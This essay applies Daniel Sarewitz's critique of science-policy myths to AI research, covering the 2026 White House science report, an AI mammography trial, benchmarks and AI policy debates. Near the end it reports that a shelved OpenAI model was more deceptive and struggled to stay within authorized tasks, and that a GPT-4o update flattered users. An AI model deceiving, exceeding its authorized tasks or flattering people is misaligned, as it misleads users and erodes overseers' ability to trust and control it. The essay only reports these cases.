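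The philosopher Philip Kitcher attacks the separation at an earlier stage, the choice of what to study. His *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) compares science to mapmaking. A hiking map shows elevation but not soil chemistry. It may be perfectly accurate, but somebody has decided whom it will serve. A good trail map also brings more hikers, who wear down the trails. In *A "Sedative" for Science Policy* (2020), Pielke adds that the frontier metaphor helps justify keeping science apart from the rest of society, an arrangement that has benefited scientists.

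Scientists can answer that they neither foresee nor control what others do with their work. CFCs are an excellent example. The engineer Thomas Midgley introduced them as refrigerants in 1928 because the gases then in use poisoned people when refrigerators leaked. Nobody knew the relevant chemistry of the upper atmosphere until Rowland and Molina worked it out 46 years later. Even scientists who foresee a danger can rarely prevent it, because other laboratories can repeat the work.

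Sarewitz agrees that nobody can predict specific outcomes. With David Guston and the political scientist Edward Woodhouse, he proposed in *A Science and Technology Policy Focus for the Bush Administration* (2001) that researchers instead draw up plausible scenarios and revise them as they learn. This is sensible because foresight improves with time. Midgley could not have known in 1928, but manufacturers had been warned after 1974, and Rowland campaigned for a ban based on his own finding. The approach works better for technologies already in view than for basic research, though, because if scientists cannot tell where a discovery will lead, a committee of ethicists or citizens probably can't either.

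### Five proposals

The book's last chapter makes five policy suggestions, and Sarewitz developed most of their themes in later articles.

Sarewitz's proposal "Expanding Diversity" would bring more kinds of people into research. It responds to his complaint that science is dominated by men, which is part of his case against the myth of unfettered research. The National Science Foundation has paid universities since 2001 to recruit and promote women in science, though the Trump administration cancelled many diversity grants in 2025. There is some evidence that the makeup of the research workforce affects what it works on. Rembrand Koning and colleagues reported in 2021 that all-female teams of inventors were 35 percent more likely than all-male teams to patent inventions for women's health.

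"Integrating the Human Element" answers the myth of the endless frontier by making the study of consequences part of research. The 2001 article suggested that every large federal program spend about 5 percent of its budget on evaluating its policies and studying its social effects. The Human Genome Project had already set aside 3 to 5 percent for ethical, legal and social questions, but money alone evidently did not give critics any power over the research. According to The Nation, the chair of the project's advisory group resigned after project leaders refused to authorize a critical study of behavioral genetics, and the group was later disbanded.

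The government tried again with nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms. In *Too Little, Too Late?*, Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) observed that experts expected it to transform society but still disagreed about what it was. Later that year the National Science Foundation funded a center at Arizona State University, led by Guston, to study nanotechnology's social effects alongside the laboratory work.

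"Honest Brokers" is about the people who stand between experts and decision-makers, so it bears on the myth of authoritativeness. Pielke later made the term famous. American Scientist illustrates his usage with a visitor looking for dinner. An advocate recommends a favorite restaurant, while an honest broker describes all of them. Congress once had an agency much like an honest broker, the Office of Technology Assessment, which set out policy options without choosing among them. Congress closed it in 1995, the year before Sarewitz's book appeared. The closure suggests that politicians may not want a broker, particularly one who shows them choices they would prefer to avoid.

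The proposal "Introducing Democracy" would give the public a part in choosing research, in response to the myths of unfettered research and accountability. The idea predates the postwar settlement. In the 1940s Senator Harley Kilgore proposed a science agency whose board would have included representatives of labor, farmers, consumers and industry along with two scientists, and Vannevar Bush wrote his report partly to block that plan. In his 1997 article for Issues in Science and Technology, Sarewitz pointed to citizen conferences on biotechnology in Denmark and Britain, and to Dutch universities that took on technical problems for local communities. He also wanted universities to reward public service as they reward publications, and supported a national forum on research goals that a Carnegie commission had recommended in 1992. By 2001 he and his co-authors were reporting little progress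 on the forum.

Smaller experiments followed. In 2014, citizens discussed NASA's plans for asteroids at forums in Phoenix and Boston that NASA sponsored and CSPO helped run. The citizens advised on a program NASA had already designed, a much smaller role than Kilgore had in mind. The legal scholar Sheila Jasanoff warned in *The Dilemma of Environmental Democracy* (1996) that scientific rigor and public participation coexist peacefully only where there is trust and community. Trust and community are scarcest in the disputes where Sarewitz most wants the public's help.

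"The Global R&D Community" extends the same concern to poor countries, which the market for research neglects, and so answers the myth of infinite benefit. Public-private partnerships on neglected diseases attempted something similar, but Sarewitz and colleagues dismissed them as charity that left poor countries no more able to do research or make drugs. A meningitis vaccine that reached West Africa in 2010 suggests they were too harsh. African officials asked for a price below fifty cents a dose, an Indian company learned to make the vaccine at that price, and the strain it targets has almost vanished from the region. The partners had established who would use the vaccine and what those users could pay before they developed it, much as Sarewitz thinks research should work.

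### Reviews and endorsements

Temple University Press advertised the book with praise from two people who already shared much of its outlook. Congressman George Brown called it "essential reading" for scientists trying to survive tumultuous times. Sarewitz had worked for Brown, so Brown was not a disinterested judge. Herman Daly, an economist at the University of Maryland, praised the book for exposing "self-serving illusions". Daly was known for arguing that economic growth must stop at the limits of the natural world, and Sarewitz's chapter on the endless frontier includes a section called "Endless Frontier, Finite Earth". Daly's praise is evidence that the book appealed to critics of growth, but not that it persuaded anyone who had disagreed.

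Independent reviews are hard to find. The publisher quotes one from the history of science journal Isis, without naming the reviewer or giving the date. The reviewer found the book clearly written and well argued, recommended it to students as an introduction, and told specialists to expect a "thought-provoking, if not historically textured, treatise". The criticism of its history is fair, given what historians have since found about the origins of the linear model. The missing historical detail matters most where Sarewitz treats fifty years of policy as the product of a few beliefs, and much less where he argues about what research can do for a court or a treaty.

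## What the five arguments say about AI research

### A successor to the Bush report

In July 2026 the White House published *Science: A New Golden Age*, a report meant to succeed Vannevar Bush's 1945 report, which Sarewitz had criticized thirty years earlier. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), wrote it in answer to a letter from President Trump that recalled Roosevelt's letter to Bush. He also tried to copy the 1945 report's typeface, according to Tech Policy Press' *OSTP vision for science is a golden age for corporations*.

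Kratsios writes that the linear model "no longer holds", because discovery now moves back and forth between scientists and engineers. He also expects artificial intelligence to change every stage of research. AI systems would read more papers than any person could, propose hypotheses and run experiments in automated laboratories. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, begun in November 2025, is connecting the department's supercomputers, data and instruments to AI. The goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years.

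Zachary Pirtle of CSPO welcomed the White House's rejection of the linear model but found traces of the model in the report. In *A better mythology for science?* he points out that Kratsios's last chapter calls science "the pool of knowledge that underlies our technological pursuit", which is nearly Bush's own image. A budget memorandum attached to the report also tells agencies to shift money toward earlier-stage research and justify any large expansion of later-stage development. Pirtle thinks these instructions may influence agencies more than the chapters on innovation. But the memorandum makes sense even to someone who rejects the linear model. American companies spend about $700 billion a year on research and development, and most of that has traditionally gone to late-stage products, so a government that wants to fund what companies neglect will favor early-stage research.

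Pirtle's colleague Mahmud Farooque makes a complaint closer to Sarewitz's. In his essay for CSPO, he grants that Kratsios wants manufacturing jobs, apprenticeships and stronger regional economies, but most of the proposals aim to speed up science, with quicker grants and bolder reviewers. Farooque asks who decides which uses of AI deserve public money, and who decides that a project has failed. The Federation of American Scientists was more favorable, calling the report "timely" and "constructive" in *What Does it Take to Deliver a New Golden Age?*

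Sarewitz seems to have written very little about AI. He was one of fifteen scholars who signed *Acknowledging AI's dark side* (Didier, Duan and colleagues, 2015), a letter objecting that a special section of the journal *Science* had been too optimistic about AI. Applying his five myths to AI therefore mostly means extending what he wrote about other fields.

### More cancers found, more hypotheses waiting

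Kratsios hopes that heart disease, cancer and other major causes of death may be overcome one by one within a generation. A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening is a good test of such hopes because it tracked the women's health as well as the software's performance. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either radiologists working with AI or the usual reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and raised no more false alarms.

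Sarewitz has not discussed this trial, but his distinction between outputs and outcomes helps interpret its results. Detecting a tumor early helps a woman only if the tumor would have harmed her and early treatment works better than late. The rate of interval cancers, which appear between screenings, is a better guide to benefit than the number of tumors detected, because interval cancers are often aggressive. They were 12 percent less common in the AI group, at 1.55 per thousand women against 1.76, but this difference could be due to chance.

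These rates imply that radiologists found about 6.4 cancers per thousand women at screening with AI and about 5.0 without it. That is 1.4 more per thousand, but only about 0.2 fewer per thousand appeared later. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have shown up at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have caused any trouble. Nobody yet knows how many were of each kind, and the trial was too short to show whether fewer women died.

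The trial is still a good argument for using AI in screening. Interim results showed a 44 percent cut in the radiologists' reading workload, and a clinic that is short of radiologists could use the time saved to screen more women. That may be the larger benefit, though the detection rate does not measure it.

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) also surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Yet 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. The respondents estimated their own time savings, and Google, which sells AI tools, helped run the study. A longer backlog need not be a loss, since a scientist with more ideas can test the best of them. But if scientists already have more hypotheses than they can test, an AI that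 supplies more will do little for the public until testing catches up.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, think AI will probably widen the existing gap between the number of papers published and scientific progress. Annual publications grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they consider, stayed constant or slowed. Kratsios cites their essay and accepts much of it. He compares AI in science to a century of putting out forest fires, in which each fire put out left more dead wood to fuel the next, so he does not believe that more papers automatically mean more progress. He proposes better checking of results, which would make science more reliable but would not determine who benefits.

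### Who chooses the research

Believers in unfettered research would let scientists choose what to study, but scientists at the frontier of AI have much less choice. Training the most capable models costs billions of dollars, and most of the engineers who can do it work at a handful of companies. In 2025 American companies committed more than $400 billion to AI infrastructure, which Kratsios says is more than the combined cost of the Apollo Program and the Manhattan Project, adjusted for inflation. Executives and investors decide how to spend that money, taking into account what customers will buy. Sarewitz's account of the market as a filter between laboratory and society fits this arrangement better than his account of free inquiry does.

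The old demand for freedom continues, but it now benefits companies. Kratsios calls for "permissionless innovation", by which he means firms should be able to build and test a technology before officials write rules for it. Bush had asked for freedom for universities partly because they were sheltered from commercial pressure. Companies cannot give that reason, though they can point out that people choose to buy their products.

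Shobita Parthasarathy, who directs the University of Michigan's science, technology and public policy program, comes close to Sarewitz's position. In the Ford School's *Parthasarathy comments on new White House science report* (2026), she says that scientific institutions have fallen out of step with the public because they have not put social needs at the center, and that the White House plan makes this worse. The school describes the plan as moving billions of dollars from academic research to technology companies. Pirtle is not sure Kratsios asks for that shift, and Kratsios writes that universities remain essential.

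The government does set some priorities. The Genesis Mission requires the Department of Energy to name at least twenty challenges, in fields such as fusion and biotechnology, and to review them every year. Kratsios reasons that AI already has plenty of capital, so officials can contribute most by directing it at important problems. Sarewitz recommended something similar in *Saving Science*. Kratsios considers AI best suited to problems with many possible solutions to search, plenty of data and a clear measure of progress. Sarewitz would probably object to these criteria, because predicting the shapes of proteins meets all of them while getting an existing drug to people who cannot afford it meets none, even if it would save many lives.

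Kratsios also imagines a future market in which AI agents compete for bounties on scientific problems, such as a million dollars for a way to attack a rare disease. This market would have the same weakness, because agents would work on a disease of poor people only if a government or charity funded the bounty.

Some people who distrust corporate control do not want more public direction. Mathew and Soete warn in *Open Science in an Age of Nationalised Scientific Purpose* that governments in America and Europe are reorganizing science around national competitiveness, weakening autonomy and international collaboration. Their warning suggests a better defense of free inquiry than the one Sarewitz attacked. If companies and governments both want AI to succeed, independent academics may be the most willing to look for its harms.

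### Benchmarks and wider duties

AI researchers judge much of their work by benchmarks, which are fixed tests for comparing systems. A good benchmark is a serious form of quality control. In the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction, organizers ask teams to predict the shapes of proteins that experimenters have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can succeed by memorizing the answers. The test gave scientists good reason to trust AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts these shapes, and its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

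A high score shows that a system does well on the test, but not who will use the system, what they will use it for or who will suffer if it fails. Sarewitz made the same point about peer review, which is now under strain even as a check on quality. One leading AI conference received about 60 percent more papers in 2025 than the year before, and Kratsios describes researchers having to review nonsensical AI-written papers while answering poor AI-written reviews of their own work.

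The historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser apply this kind of argument to AI. In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, they examine early nuclear weapons, the biotechnology of the 1970s and polygraph testing. They conclude that self-policing by technical experts is "never enough" to earn public trust, and that AI needs continuing democratic oversight.

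OpenAI supplied a counterexample in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The article also cites the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI evidently gave up revenue because of how the model might behave in the world, and so acted on a wider duty than getting a good score.

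The decision shows that developers can hold themselves to standards beyond technical quality. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. The public had no say in that standard and would have had none if the company had changed it.

### Evidence and consensus in AI policy

Kratsios wants regulators to wait for evidence from real use, and says they can get it only by letting companies experiment. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue nearly the opposite in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They point out that tobacco and oil companies also tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and employ many of the people who study AI, and harms that are new or hard to measure attract less research. Demanding strong evidence before any rule would therefore favor the companies. Casper and his coauthors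 propose rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to register models and report incidents, along with protection for whistleblowers.

Rishi Bommasani is more confident about what scientists could settle together. In *NeurIPS Should Lead Scientific Consensus on AI Policy* (2025), he observes that many groups produce evidence about AI and a few summarize it, but none has the job of establishing what researchers agree on. He wants NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference, to take on that job, using the IPCC, the international climate panel, as a model. He rejects the objection that AI researchers disagree too much to reach a consensus.

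Sarewitz took part in neither discussion, but his work on climate gives reasons to doubt that a consensus would settle policy. The IPCC achieved wide agreement on the science, but American policy kept reversing. AI disputes also mix questions of fact with questions of value. Researchers can test whether a model helps a beginner to make a dangerous virus, and if it plainly does, most governments will probably want to act. Whether a country should slow AI development to protect jobs depends largely on how people weigh those jobs against cheaper services and faster research, and a panel of computer scientists has no special authority to make that choice for them.

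An AI panel would also have less time than the IPCC. Climate scientists can study the same planet for decades, but by the time a careful report on AI is published, companies may have replaced the models it describes. The proposal to make companies report what they know therefore has an advantage over a slow search for agreement. Reporting rules would also be useful to people with quite different values. But politicians would still have to choose, and firms would still dispute which incidents they had to report.

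### Consequences as part of the research

In their public statements, many leading AI developers reject the myth of the endless frontier. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. AI companies also employ people to study how their models could deceive users or help criminals, and some of that work informs training. This practice is close to the scenario planning that Sarewitz, Guston and Woodhouse proposed in 2001.

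The companies are more selective about which consequences they consider when they decide whether to release a model. Their published safety policies deal mainly with dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. Several companies also study how AI affects employment, but none is known to have withheld a model because it would put people out of work. A critic in Sarewitz's tradition would say that the companies have made some consequences part of their research and left the others to politics.

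That division has some merit. A developer can retrain a model that gives dangerous advice, but only a government can reform unemployment insurance, and few people would want a software company to decide which occupations should survive. The division becomes a problem when a company claims credit for the growth its products will bring but treats the lost jobs as someone else's responsibility.

AI developers also use a version of the old defense that another laboratory would make the discovery anyway. They say that a company that stops would only give the lead to a less careful competitor. This is sometimes true, but every competitor can say the same, so the argument is a better reason for common rules than an excuse for any one company.

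### Where the analogy fails

Sarewitz wrote about what scientists owed to the taxpayers who supported them. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, so his argument loses much of its original force, and Congress cannot redirect the work by changing a grant program. Governments still have influence because they buy AI systems, license power plants for data centers, own valuable data and decide who is liable for harm. But these powers mostly let them limit or encourage what companies have already chosen to do. His proposals for giving citizens a part in choosing research would need a route other than public grants.

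AI research is also much closer to its products than the biomedicine that worried Sarewitz. He thought technology served as a check on science, and by that standard AI research should do well, since millions of users quickly find out whether a model can write a working program. Users are poorer judges of some other qualities. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company later said that training on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed. Contact with users had helped cause the fault, though it also exposed it quickly. User ratings also leave out people who are harmed by a product they never use, such as workers it replaces.

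Optimists think the comparison with postwar science is misleading because AI could make expert labor, which has always been scarce, abundant. In *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, cpwalker recounts a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. In February 2026 Amodei said he was 90 percent confident of having "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years.

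AI can suddenly speed up research, as it has in mathematics. Early in 2024 mathematicians set out to write a computer-checkable proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out. After 18 months more than twenty people had made progress but were stuck on the hardest parts. In September 2025 a start-up using AI finished the proof in three weeks, and AI systems have since solved far harder problems. Kratsios expects similar gains wherever checking an answer is easier than finding one. He also thinks automated laboratories could cut the time between discovering a new material and using it from as much as twenty years to about two.

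Optimists can answer Sarewitz on distribution too. Once a company has trained a model, it can serve one more patient or student for very little, so a clinic that could never hire a specialist might still get expert advice. AI could also help with the work after discovery, by designing cheaper factories or planning vaccine deliveries. If research on a neglected disease costs a tenth as much, a small charity can pay for it. The price of a treatment can also fall, as it did for AIDS drugs. Even if only a fraction of what Amodei predicts comes true, it could save more lives than dividing today's research budget more fairly.

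This case is strong, and nothing in *Frontiers of Illusion* refutes it. The book gives reasons to expect delays between discovery and benefit, and Kratsios himself names several. Cells take time to divide, factories take time to build, and regulators and hospitals change slowly. The Swedish researchers had to wait about two years after each screening to learn which women developed interval cancers, and faster software would not have shortened the wait. Cheap expert advice does little for a patient whose clinic has no drugs. AI may remove many of the scientific obstacles to better health while leaving the ones Sarewitz cared about most.

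Faster research would also leave less time to correct mistakes. Scenario planning assumes that people can learn about a technology before it is widely used. The ozone treaty came thirteen years after the first warning, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, about seven weeks after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1.
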